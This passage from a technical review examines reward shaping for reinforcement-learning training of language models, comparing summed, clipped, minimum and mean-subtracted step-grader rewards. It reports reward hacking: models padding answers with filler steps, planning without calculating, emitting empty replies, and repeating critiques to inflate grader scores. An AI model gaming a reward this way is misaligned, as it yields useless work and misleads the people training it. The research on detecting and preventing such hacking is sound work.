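SHAPE shortened answers by 23% to 32% and raised accuracy by 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Discounting's penalty on length can't account for all of the shortening, because MRT has no length term and still shortened the first model's answers by 24%. Varying the lowest discount gives better evidence that the penalty has an effect. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the first model's answers averaged 6,340 tokens when the lowest discount was 0.95, 6,164 at 0.9, 5,720 at 0.8 and 4,580 at 0.7.

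Models trained on correctness alone sometimes wrote until they reached the limit of 32,000 tokens, apparently stuck in loops, and SHAPE largely eliminated these runs. The formula also does not support Ai and colleagues' explanation for this improvement, which is that the tax ends hopeless attempts early. If an attempt's potential stays at 0, the tax is zero at any length, so the improvement must have another cause. Perhaps the model learned a more concise style on problems it could solve.

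Ai and colleagues set the floor of 0.9 empirically and offer a separate argument for why it works. A segment that improves the potential should not receive a negative step reward, so γ_k must exceed Φ(s_k)/Φ(s_{k+1}). With potentials measured in eighths, the hardest case is a rise from 7/8 to 1, where γ_k must exceed 0.875, which 0.9 does. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* derives the same inequality for single steps, where it is harder to satisfy because one token seldom changes the potential much. At γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.5, any gain below about 0.005 earns a negative reward.

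Ai and colleagues report that performance collapsed with a floor of 0.7. They call this "mathematically inevitable" because a rise from 5/8 to 7/8 then gives a reward of −0.0125. But a floor of 0.8 also violates their condition, and with that floor accuracy on the 2024 examination changed by less than one percentage point.

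## Adding a step grader's scores to the correctness reward

SHAPE limits the pressure on length by using few segments and potentials that mostly cancel. The most common way of using a step grader has neither safeguard. The grader is a process reward model, a network trained to judge single steps of a solution. It scores each step, and the trainer adds all the scores to a correctness reward of 0 or 1. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most methods that train with such a network maximize the cumulative score.

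### More steps or fewer

If the grader gives an answer's n steps the scores q₁ to q_n and each score has weight w, the summed bonus is

B(y) = w · (q₁ + … + q_n) = w · n · (average score).

The total therefore depends on the number of steps as much as on their quality. When the scores are probabilities, every additional step raises the total, even if the grader gives it a near-zero probability of being correct.

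Suppose a wrong answer has 20 steps that score 0.6 each, and a correct one has 5 steps that score 0.9 each. The step scores sum to 12 and 4.5. If these sums are multiplied by a weight w and added to a correctness reward of 0 or 1, the totals are 12w and 1 + 4.5w, so the wrong answer gets more reward when w is above about 0.133. At w = 0.1 the correct answer is ahead, by 1.45 to 1.2, but five more steps scoring 0.6 would put the wrong one ahead. Even at w = 0.01, a wrong answer needs only 175 such steps to get more reward than the correct one.

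Because the length limit caps the number of steps, a small enough weight ensures that every correct answer earns more reward than any incorrect one. If an answer can have up to 1,000 steps, any weight below 0.001 is safe. But at w = 0.001, a step that scores 0.9 adds only 0.0003 more reward than one that scores 0.6, so little of the grader's feedback remains.

Scores that are never positive favor solutions with fewer steps instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines the process reward as the logarithm of the probability that a step is correct, so every step lowers the total unless the grader is certain the step is correct. This penalty makes some sense, because if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps being right, the logarithms add up to the logarithm of the probability that the whole solution is right, and a longer solution has more places to go wrong. But the penalty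 can also rank a wrong answer above a correct one. A step with probability 0.9 scores about −0.105, and 20 of them add up to −2.11. At weight 1, a correct answer with 20 such steps has a total of −1.11, which is lower than the −0.92 for a wrong guess in a single step with probability 0.4.

Subtracting a constant from every score changes which steps reward length and which penalize it. With 0.5 subtracted, the 20 steps at 0.6 and the 5 steps at 0.9 both sum to 2, so the correct answer wins at any weight. But longer answers still gain from steps that score above the constant and lose from steps that score below it.

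### A bonus paid once

If an answer gets a bonus only when it first reaches a milestone, repeating the milestone adds no reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) discusses this for agents in small grid worlds, where a typical milestone bonus is 0.2 for picking up a key. A language model wrote the reward functions, and each function had a memory that lasted for one run, so it could record that it had already given a bonus. For text, the prefix already serves as this memory.

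Wang and colleagues point out that a one-time bonus can still change which runs an agent prefers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and any answer earns an extra 0.2 the first time it checks its result. Correct answers with a check now score higher than correct answers without one, so the set of optimal policies shrinks. A wrong answer with a check earns only 0.2, far less than any correct answer. But with five different milestones worth 0.2 each, a wrong answer that reaches all of them ties with a correct one that reaches none.

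Without discounting, a bonus for a milestone that every successful run must pass is harmless. If the goal is behind a locked door, every successful run must pick up the key, so each gets the same 0.2 bonus, and no failed run gets a larger one. With discounting, the bonus also rewards picking up the key early.

Bonuses without a guarantee can help or hurt. On a task with a key and a door, agents trained without extra rewards succeeded 2.3% of the time. When the language model wrote a reward function and revised it after short trial runs, success rose to 97.6%. On a lava-avoidance task, functions written in one attempt lowered average success from 64.4% to 38.2%, though results varied widely between runs. One of the automatic checks Wang and colleagues used to revise the functions flags an average shaped reward above 0.5 combined with a success rate below 20%, because the agent may then be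 collecting bonuses without finishing the task.

### Steps that only collect rewards

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, documented how a model behaves when its reward includes the raw sum of its step scores. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems. A larger model produced labels for the grader by making eight attempts to complete each partial solution, and a step counted as correct if at least one attempt succeeded. The training reward was the sum of the step scores, each with weight 1, plus 5 for a correct final answer.

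The model learned to write more and more short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, some of them only a single word or an emoji. In one answer, about the tenth term of a sequence, the step "Understand pattern" scored 0.98 and "Establish formula" scored 0.96. Some of the later filler scored lower, such as a step that said only "ready" and got 0.12. But 42 steps at 0.12 add up to more than the reward for a correct answer, which is at most 5. The whole answer had a return of 146.42, and since no step can score above 1, it must have had at least 142 steps.

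Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, Clip, replaces each score q with min(q − η, 0), where η is a threshold. A step above the threshold gets 0, and a step below it gets a penalty equal to its shortfall. The summed bonus is therefore minus the total shortfall, and adding steps can't raise it. With η = 0.7, the wrong answer with 20 steps at 0.6 gets −2 and the correct one with 5 steps at 0.9 gets 0. Clip now favours fewer steps, at least when the steps are weak. A correct answer with 20 steps at 0.6 would also get −2, so with a correctness reward of 1 its total would be lower than that of a wrong one-step answer that scores above 0.7. The reward of 5 prevents this as long as the shortfalls add up to less than 5.

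The second remedy, Delta, pays each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its whole score and the last step gets nothing. For an answer with K steps, the sum is

(q₁ − q₂) + (q₂ − q₃) + … + (q_{K−2} − q_{K−1}) + q_{K−1} = q₁.

Everything cancels except the first step's score. An answer with only one step gets 0, because its first step is also its last. Delta therefore bounds the bonus but doesn't make it the same for every answer. Since no bonus exceeds 1 and a correct answer earns 5, a wrong answer can't earn the highest reward. However, the optimal policies are now those that write correct answers with the highest-scoring first step.

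The table shows accuracy on the MATH benchmark, both when the model always takes its most probable token and when it samples. Before training, the figures were 24.9% and 16.8%.

| Reward | Summed bonus | Most probable token | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0 | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| With raw scores | Sum of all scores | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| With Clip | Minus the total shortfall | 30.3 | 28.4 |
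| With Delta | First step's score | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| With Clip, then Delta | Minus the first step's shortfall | 31.4 | 28.2 |

The figures for raw scores come from the first of five rounds of training because accuracy dropped sharply in later rounds. Normalizing the scores only postponed the decline, and accuracy fell from 29.7% after two rounds to 12.4% after five. Clip and Delta restored the lost accuracy but added little beyond that. Across six models, using both instead of correctness alone changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points when the model always chose its most probable next token.

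Delta's total contains only the first score, but the later scores still influence training because the algorithm credits each step with its reward-to-go, the sum of rewards from that step to the end. Suppose the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7. Delta gives them rewards of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.7, and the last step gets 0. The rewards-to-go are 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0, so each step before the last is credited with its own score. Gao and colleagues prove that this holds in general.

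This credit doesn't match the total that Delta appears to maximize. Leaving earlier rewards out of a step's credit is valid only if the step can't affect them. Under Delta, step 2 affects the reward for step 1, which contains −q₂. Counting that term would cancel the credit step 2 receives for its score. Because the algorithm leaves it out, it pushes each step towards a high score of its own, although later scores don't change the answer's total.

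The same credit gives the model an incentive to delay finishing. The last step gets credit only for correctness, while a filler step that scores 0.95 gets an extra 0.95 and barely changes the chance of a correct answer. Applying Clip before Delta removes this incentive because no step can then get a positive score. This combination had the highest accuracy when the model took its most probable token, but its margin over Delta alone was under one percentage point, and training with Delta alone was also stable.

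Repetition is still a problem in newer work. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that writes critiques and earns a process reward when they resemble human critiques. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, so its responses became excessively long and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The remedy was to tell the grader to check for repeated arguments first.

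### Valuing an answer by its weakest step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute the problem to summing the step scores. They note that when people use a step grader to choose among finished answers, they usually rank each answer by its lowest step score, whereas training maximizes the sum. They propose training on the minimum instead.

The sum and the minimum of the step scores can rank answers in opposite ways. Four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have a sum of 3.0 and a minimum of 0.3, while two steps at 0.5 have a sum of 1.0 and a minimum of 0.5. Replacing the sum with the minimum can therefore stabilize training, but it also changes the goal. The minimum limits the bonus to the range of a single score. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and have a weight below 1, every correct answer outranks every wrong one, regardless of length, but correct answers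 with different minimums still get different bonuses.

To implement this without rewriting the training algorithm, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight before adding them up. The weight for step i is

exp(−qᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−qⱼ/T),

so low scores count most. As the temperature T approaches zero, the worst step gets all the weight and the sum becomes the minimum. Steps up to and including the worst one are then credited with its score, and later steps with nothing.

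At the temperature they used, 0.1, the result is only close to the minimum, and padding can still raise it. A single step that scores 0.6 gives a total of 0.6. If 20 steps that score 0.9 are added, each has about a twentieth of the weak step's weight, so together they count about as much as it does, and the total rises to about 0.75. Adding more of these steps can't raise the total above 0.9, whereas the raw sum is already 18.6 with 20 of them.

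Cheng and colleagues trained three open models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. The reward was the grader's scores alone, correctness alone, or the grader's scores on every problem plus correctness on a tenth of them. With summed scores, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at training step 25, whether or not it also received correctness rewards. By step 80, its average over five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. The model had learned to describe how one might solve a problem without solving it. The grader gave high scores to planning steps and negative scores to wrong calculations, so the model got the highest total by planning and then not calculating.

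With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. Across five benchmarks, the grader alone averaged 49.3%, correctness alone 48.3% and the combination 53.3%. Nearly all of the combination's advantage comes from one competition benchmark, on which it scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60%. On the remaining four, the combination averaged about 46% and the others about 45% each. The evidence that summing fails is therefore much stronger than the evidence that adding the grader improves on correctness alone.

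The minimum also favors answers with fewer steps, because an additional step can lower it or leave it unchanged but never raise it. The safest answer is therefore one short step that the grader scores highly. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model with the grader alone, it eventually produced replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all, and the grader gave them high scores. This began around training step 270 in the run they describe, and every run without correctness rewards ended the same way. They attribute this to the grader's design, since a network that reads from left to right has no information about whether more text will follow. In another variant, the model avoided the blank lines that separate steps, so a long solution counted as one step. They trace that to a baseline that penalized answers with more steps.

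*PRPO* (2026) criticizes the minimum for discarding most of the grader's information, especially the high scores. An average would use every score, and Liu and colleagues describe an earlier method that combines the average score with correctness, using weights λ and 1 − λ. With λ below one half, every correct answer outranks every wrong one, because the average can't exceed 1. But a model can also raise the average by padding its solution with high-scoring steps. A solution with four steps at 0.9 and one at 0.3 averages 0.78, and five more steps at 0.9 raise that to 0.84 without fixing the bad step.

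*Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) compares the average and the minimum of a grader's scores as rewards for training on multiple-choice medical questions, without using known answers. With the average, the reward approached its maximum of 1 while accuracy fell to 0.9 percentage points below the untrained model's. With the minimum, accuracy improved and stayed above its starting level.

### Credit for a sound beginning

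Other recent methods use the grader only to find the first mistake in a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues examined 3,000 wrong answers from training and found that 88% began with at least one correct step. On average, the correct beginning made up 34% of the steps. They also tested the model on 30 competition problems by letting it continue from its own correct beginnings. It solved 8 problems at least once this way after failing them in all 32 attempts from scratch.

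They therefore give a wrong answer a single reward α, between 0 and 1, at the end of its correct beginning or at an earlier point in it. A correct answer gets 1 as usual. Ten correct steps earn no more than one step does, so a longer correct beginning doesn't raise the total. If α is below 1 and some correct answer is reachable, the optimal policies are exactly the original ones, because correct answers get no bonus and a wrong answer's bonus is too small to raise its total to 1.

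Among models that are not yet optimal, the combined reward can rank a less accurate one higher. With α = 0.5, a model that is right 20% of the time and always starts its wrong answers well averages a reward of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. One that is right 30% of the time but makes its first mistake immediately when it is wrong averages 0.3. Preferring the first model may be sensible early in training, since good beginnings can lead to correct answers later. Liu and colleagues prove that in a simplified tree of H steps where correct paths are rare, learning from correctness alone takes a number of samples that grows roughly as 2^H/H, while learning from their reward takes a number roughly proportional to H.

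*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much credit the correct beginning of a wrong answer should get. A stronger model locates the first mistake, and each token before it gets λ times the credit of a token in a correct answer. The method then shifts all credits so that they average zero. The results are for a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
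|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 61.7% | 1,279 |
| λ = 0 | 65.7% | 1,506 |
| λ = 0.5 | 64.7% | 1,481 |
| λ = 1 | 64.0% | 1,959 |

Han and colleagues attribute the longer answers at λ = 1 to an incentive to extend the part that is already right before attempting anything difficult. The comparison supports this explanation only for full credit, because λ = 0.5 did not lengthen answers relative to λ = 0. Even at λ = 0, answers became longer than with the correctness reward alone, so some of the growth must have another cause. As a further precaution, an answer that reaches the length limit gets no credit for its beginning.

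### Changing the optimum on purpose

Policy invariance is worth having only if the outcome reward expresses what the designer wants. A correctness reward gives a lucky guess and a sound proof the same score of 1. In the *Cliff* experiments, the stronger model and the automatic answer checker agreed on 85% to 90% of answers during training, and some of the disagreements were answers the checker accepted and the stronger model rejected. Some of those rejections may be the stronger model's errors, but a checker that compares only final results can't detect flawed reasoning. For a tutor or an assistant whose work people read, sound reasoning may be part of the task. In that case, a bonus that removes lucky guesses from the optimal set does what the designer intended, as the thinking score did among correct answers.

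Several schemes from 2026 include such preferences explicitly. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) adds verified step rewards to the outcome reward so that attempts with the same outcome can get different credit. An attempt that never finishes gets an outcome reward of 0 but keeps its step rewards. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) gives higher rewards to solutions with a high density of useful steps and few redundant or mistaken ones. It multiplies these measures together with a factor that falls slowly with length, because in a sum a good score for length could cancel a bad score for quality.

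This defence depends on the grader. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if the grader rewards steps that only look plausible, a model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. *VeriGate* (2026) says that a trustworthy answer checker is hard to exploit, whereas a step grader is a learned model with biases. These risks are a reason to use step scores only to rank equally correct answers, which requires the difference between any two answers' bonuses to be smaller than the correctness reward.

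Raw sums don't meet this requirement, and they can also fail to reward sound reasoning. For example, suppose one correct answer has five steps scored 0.9, and another has five steps scored 0.9 plus five flawed steps scored 0.3. The sum is 4.5 for the sound answer and 6.0 for the flawed one, so training favours the flawed reasoning. The average and the minimum both rank the sound answer higher. If a designer wants the grader's scores to guide learning without creating a lasting preference among answers, a different correction is needed to make the totals equal.

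## Making every finished answer's bonuses add up to the same total

The simplest way to make the totals equal is to subtract an average. In the extended abstract *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) subtract the mean of an answer's step scores from each score. Without discounting, the corrected scores of every finished answer add up to zero, however many steps it has, so adding them leaves the best policies unchanged for any outcome reward.

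This removes the advantage of padding. The last section ended by comparing two correct answers, one with five steps scored 0.9 and another that adds five flawed steps scored 0.3. The second answer's mean is 0.6, so its sound steps now get 0.3, its flawed steps get −0.3, and its total falls from 6.0 to 0. But each step's bonus now depends only on how its score compares with the others in the same answer. In the first answer every score equals the mean, so every step gets 0. Every step would also get 0 in an answer with ten flawed steps scored 0.3.

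### Paying the bonuses back

Mean subtraction grew out of work on exploration in simple games, where researchers reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the agent receives these bonuses as usual until the last step, which subtracts their total so far. This has the same effect as setting the terminal potential to zero, but the designer doesn't have to write down a potential.

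*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* generalised the idea to any schedule that takes back each bonus exactly once in total and never before the agent has received it. For an answer with three steps scored 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the schedules compare as follows.

| Correction | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Pay back everything at the end | 0.9 | 0.4 | −1.3 | 0 |
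| Pay back each bonus one step later | 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Subtract the mean | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0 |

Subtracting the mean takes back a third of every bonus at each of the three steps. The reward for step 1 therefore already includes a deduction for the bonuses at steps 2 and 3, which breaks the rule against taking a bonus back early. Forbes and colleagues drop this rule on purpose and present the result as more general and easier to compute. The order of the deductions can change the training signal but not the total.

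The 2024 experiments show that a large deduction at the end can be a problem for learning. In a small grid world, an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, with a bonus that shrank each time it returned to the same place. With the largest bonus tested, an agent that kept its bonuses settled on a successful policy after 6.07 million training steps. An agent that had all its bonuses deducted at the end never did, and neither did an agent without bonuses. Forbes and colleagues suggest that the final deduction makes the early part of a run look good and the late part look bad. When they also subtracted a running average of recent bonuses at each step, the agent succeeded after 1.26 million steps. That average came from earlier training, not the current run, so it did not depend on what the agent was about to do.

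Discounting makes the final deduction much larger. A bonus from the first of 1,000 steps has to be multiplied by 1/γ^999 when it is deducted at the last step, which is about 23,000 when γ is 0.99. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025), agents whose bonuses were deducted at the end never scored a point in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with long episodes and rare rewards. Language-model training usually has γ = 1, which avoids this problem.

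### Correcting only what would change the best answer

The failure in Montezuma's Revenge led to a second method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), which doesn't require equal totals. If the outcome reward is known to be 0 or 1, shaping leaves the best policy unchanged as long as all correct answers have the same total bonus and no wrong answer's total exceeds theirs by 1 or more. ADOPS changes the bonuses only as much as needed to meet this condition.

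For a given prefix s, let U(s) be the bonus that the answer still has to collect from there on. Let U\*(s) be the largest such bonus among the correct continuations of s, or 0 if that is larger. The version for language models adds the following to the step reward at s, where ε is a small positive number:

correct answer: max(0, U\*(s) − U(s))

wrong answer: min(0, 1 + U\*(s) − U(s) − ε).

The first line raises the score of every correct answer to that of the highest-scoring correct one. The second lowers a wrong answer's score only if it would otherwise reach that level. The corrections have to be computed from the last step back to the first, each including the effect of those already made at later steps. Otherwise the formula corrects the same shortfall at several steps.

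At weight 2, the four endings from earlier have totals of 2.4 for A1, 3.0 for the wrong A2, 2.8 for B1 and 0.6 for the wrong B2. ADOPS raises A1 to 2.8 and lowers A2 to just under 2.4 without changing B1 or B2, so A1 and B1 are tied for best again.

Wrong answers still get different bonuses, which can affect how a model that makes mistakes learns. At weight 1, ADOPS gives both correct endings 1.9, but gives A2 1.5 and B2 0.3. A model that picks endings at random averages 1.7 after A and 1.1 after B, so training favours A even though both openings lead to a correct answer half the time. With mean subtraction, both openings average 0.5.

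The 2025 version needed a critic, a network that predicts future reward. The 2026 version compares finished answers instead, which is possible because appending a step to a text always has the same result. In training, U\* can only come from sampled answers, so the correct answers have equal totals within that sample but not necessarily across all possible answers.

The proof for the 2025 version also assumes that training settles only on stable policies, roughly those where changing a single action would never be clearly better. In Montezuma's Revenge, all the variants of ADOPS beat the earlier corrections. The best variant left the exploration bonus uncorrected at first and phased the correction in during training. It also beat the uncorrected bonus (p = 0.038, 20 runs each).

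### A test on finished answers

Forbes and colleagues tested both corrections on text using VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 answers to 5,750 prompts from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many subjects. The dataset records whether each answer is correct and labels each step 1 if good or −1 if poor. The researchers added the step labels to the correctness reward and checked which answers to each prompt had the highest total.

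The table gives the percentage of all answers that fall into each of four groups. True positives are correct answers that reach the highest total, and false positives are wrong answers that reach it. True negatives are wrong answers that fall short of it, and false negatives are correct answers that fall short. Delta is Gao and colleagues' method, which cancels every step's score except the first.

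| Step rewards | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | 7.4 | 44.8 | 3.2 | 44.6 |
| Delta | 51.6 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 34.2 |
| Mean subtraction | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |
| ADOPS | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |

With raw labels, most correct answers fall short of the top. Many presumably lose to another correct answer with more good steps, which leaves fewer optimal answers but adds no wrong ones. The false positives are more serious. They make up 3.2% of all answers, and only 10.6% of answers reach the top, so about 30% of the answers that a model would learn to prefer are wrong.

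Delta has few false negatives because its bonus is just the first step's label, which nearly all correct answers seem to share. Its false positives (13.5%) are harder to interpret, because a good part of them must come from prompts where no sampled answer was correct, so there was no correct answer to displace. If a prompt has any correct answer, a wrong one can normally score highest only by beating all the correct ones, each of which then counts as a false negative. With about 15 answers per prompt, the roughly 500 false negatives can account for only some of the more than 11,000 false positives.

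The zeros for the two corrections follow from their definitions. After mean subtraction, every answer's total equals its correctness reward, so a correct answer outranks every wrong one on any dataset. The test is better evidence that raw step labels create a problem than that the corrections help a model learn. Forbes and colleagues analysed existing answers and report no training run.

### Spreading the final reward over the tokens

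Another way to control the total is to divide up the outcome reward itself. The attention-based method of Chan and colleagues gives each token a share of the final score. In the version they used for training, a token with attention weight α_t receives β · α_t · R(y), and the last token also receives (1 − β) · R(y), for some β between 0 and 1. The attention weights add up to 1, so the total is

β · R(y) + (1 − β) · R(y) = R(y).

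The bonuses relative to the original reward add up to zero for every answer, as they do after mean subtraction.

Chan and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: writing positive film reviews, summarising Reddit posts and answering a single message from a user. They compared it with giving the whole reward at the end and with splitting it uniformly across tokens. The table gives the reward averaged over training, with 95% confidence intervals, so it reflects the speed of learning as well as the final reward.

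| Task | Attention weights | All at the end | Uniform split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (GPT-2) | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Summaries (GPT-J, 6 billion parameters) | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
| Dialogue (OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters) | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

On film reviews, the attention-based method needed fewer than half the training steps to match the best result of the ordinary reward. In dialogue, AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic judge, chose its responses 69% of the time. But the uniform split, which doesn't use attention, achieved about 86% of the gain in dialogue, and the difference between the two methods in summaries is within the margin of error. When Chan and colleagues forced the film reviews to be longer, training with a single final reward often broke down, while every method that gave rewards along the way remained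 stable. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving rewards earlier, however they are divided.

Attention weights are also a crude measure of credit. They are never negative, so in an answer with a positive score, even bad passages earn positive rewards. *SCAR* (2025) calls them a heuristic proxy for importance and instead uses Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. A passage's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the passages could be added. Suppose passage A scores 0.2 alone, passage B scores 0.4 alone, and together they score 1. A contributes 0.2 if it is added first and 0.6 if it is added second, so its share is 0.4. By the same reasoning, B's share is 0.6. The shares again add up to the score of the whole answer. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) likewise describes the method as redistributing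 the final reward.

### Past bonuses as a baseline

If the step rewards leave every answer's total unchanged, how much they help, if at all, depends on how the learner uses rewards.

Many training algorithms for language models follow the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model raises its expected reward fastest. They sample an answer and change the probability of each of its tokens in proportion to a credit, upwards if the credit is positive and downwards if it is negative. The usual credit for a step is its reward-to-go. If the bonuses add up to zero, those still to come are minus those already paid, so the reward-to-go at step t is

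R(y) − (F₁ + … + F_{t−1}).

If each step reward depends only on the text up to that step, the sum in brackets is fixed before the model chooses step t. Subtracting such a number, called a baseline, doesn't change the average update. This is because the probabilities of all possible next steps add up to 1, so raising some must lower others. If every choice received the same credit, the upward and downward changes would cancel on average. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any number that depends only on the prefix.

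The baseline does change how much single updates vary. Suppose the model has written A and chooses the correct A1 or the wrong A2 with equal probability. Sampling either ending with credit c moves the log-odds towards it by c/2. Without step rewards, the credits are 1 for A1 and 0 for A2, so the updates towards A1 are 0.5 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25. If a good grader gives A a bonus of 0.6, which is subtracted at the end, the credits become 0.4 and −0.6. The updates towards A1 are then 0.2 and 0.3, with the same average but a standard deviation of 0.05. If a poor grader gives A a bonus of −1 instead, the credits become 2 and 1. The updates are then 1.0 towards A1 and 0.5 away from it, which still average 0.25 but have a standard deviation of 0.75.

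An accurate grader can therefore speed up learning by making the updates less noisy, so the objection is wrong about noise for this kind of learner. It is right about the direction of the updates, though. The grader's preference for A over B doesn't affect the choice between them, because the reward-to-go of the first step includes both the bonus of 0.6 and its repayment. If the model never solves a problem, R is 0 for every answer it samples, and the average update is zero whatever the step scores are.

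He and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from the same fact. Suppose an answer's reward is the sum of unknown true rewards for its tokens. At any token, that sum includes the rewards already earned, which act as a baseline, and the rewards still to come. Crediting every token with the whole sum therefore gives the same average update as crediting it with its true reward-to-go, so training doesn't require knowing the token rewards. They also question where the gains of methods like the attention-based one come from, since the learner might be benefiting from extra information in the reward model. However, their theorem is about averages, and two estimates with the same average can need very different numbers of samples.

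### Bonuses as starting values

Learners that estimate values step by step can use the grader's preference between A and B. This follows from Wiewiora's equivalence between potential-based rewards and starting values.

Suppose the learner's table is all zeros. When it first writes A, it moves the value of that choice towards 0.6 + 0, the step reward plus the best value recorded at A. A learner without step rewards whose table starts at 0.6 for both endings of A would move the value of that choice towards 0 + 0.6. Both learners now prefer A to any opening they value less, before either has seen a finished answer. Once they have learned the endings' values, the preference disappears unless the outcomes support it.

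Chan and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which can combine both effects. PPO trains a critic alongside the model and mixes the critic's predictions with the observed rewards. Suppose the potential depends only on the prefix and the critic has fully learned the shaped values, which are the original values V minus Φ. The one-step credit before the end of the answer is then

[Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + [V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = V(s′) − V(s),

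and the potential has no effect. While the critic is still inaccurate, a bonus can guide the model before the outcome does. In the dialogue experiment the critic's error was much smaller with attention-based rewards than with a single final reward, and Chan and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the better responses.

### When a step's reward depends on later text

The argument about baselines fails for mean subtraction, as it does for Delta, because the reward for an early step depends on later scores.

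Take an answer with two steps scored q₁ and q₂. Mean subtraction turns the scores into (q₁ − q₂)/2 and (q₂ − q₁)/2. They add up to zero, so the answer's return is R. But the reward-to-go of the second step is

R + (q₂ − q₁)/2,

which grows with the second step's own score. The matching deduction is in the reward for the first step, which the credit for the second step leaves out.

The opening A scores 0.6. Of its two endings, the correct one, A1, scores 0.1 and the wrong one, A2, scores 0.9. If the scores have weight w, the credits for the last step are 1 − 0.25w for A1 and 0.15w for A2. At w = 1, A1's credit is higher by 0.6, compared with 1 at w = 0. At w = 3, the credits are 0.25 and 0.45, so training favours the wrong ending, even though the answers' total rewards are still 1 and 0.

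The labels in VersaPRM are large enough for this to happen at weight 1. Suppose two ten-step answers differ only in the last step, and the grader wrongly labels the correct ending −1 and the wrong ending 1. After mean subtraction, the last step's reward is 1.8 higher for the wrong ending, which outweighs the correctness reward of 1. The test of Forbes and colleagues compares totals, so it would still classify both answers correctly.

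The 2024 theorem rules out mean subtraction because it requires more than equal totals. At every step, the expected shaping reward still to come must not depend on the action chosen there. Subtracting all the earlier bonuses at the end meets this condition, since the amount still to come is always minus the sum of the bonuses already given. Mean subtraction meets it only at the first step. Crediting every step with the answer's whole return avoids the problem, but that return is R, so the step scores then have no effect.

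ADOPS also depends on later text, because its correction uses the final outcome. But if the corrections run backwards as described, the correct ending has the higher credit at each step too. After A at weight 3, the correct ending gets 1.3 and the wrong one gets 1.3 − ε. The best policy is therefore preserved, but when ε is small, the two credits are nearly equal and give the model little help in finding it.

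Attention-based shares have the same defect as mean subtraction. Suppose two answers share their first token. The better answer scores 1 and has attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the worse one scores 0.8 and has weights of 0.2 and 0.8. If the whole score is divided among the tokens, the second token gets 0.1 in the better answer and 0.64 in the worse one. The theorem of He and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a token's reward depends only on the prefix and the token. The bias did no visible harm on film reviews, where the average reward rose steadily as Chan and colleagues moved more of it from the end of the answer to the individual tokens.

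### Normalising within a group

Many current systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which adjusts each reward by its group's mean and standard deviation, as in the experiments with the thinking score. If the software computes one total per answer and credits every token with it, step rewards that add up to zero cancel out before they can affect training, so the model learns exactly what it would from correctness alone. It learns nothing from a group whose answers are all correct or all wrong, a weakness of GRPO that *VeriGate* calls zero-gradient collapse.

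The group's mean includes the answer's own reward, so it isn't strictly a baseline either. Han and Hu show that this is harmless when the software only subtracts the mean, because the result is the same as subtracting the mean of the other answers and multiplying the update by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. With rewards of 1 and 0 in a group of two, subtracting the group's mean gives credits of 0.5 and −0.5, which are half the credits from subtracting the other answer's reward. Subtracting an answer's own mean from its step scores has no such equivalent, because it changes the credits of different steps by different amounts.

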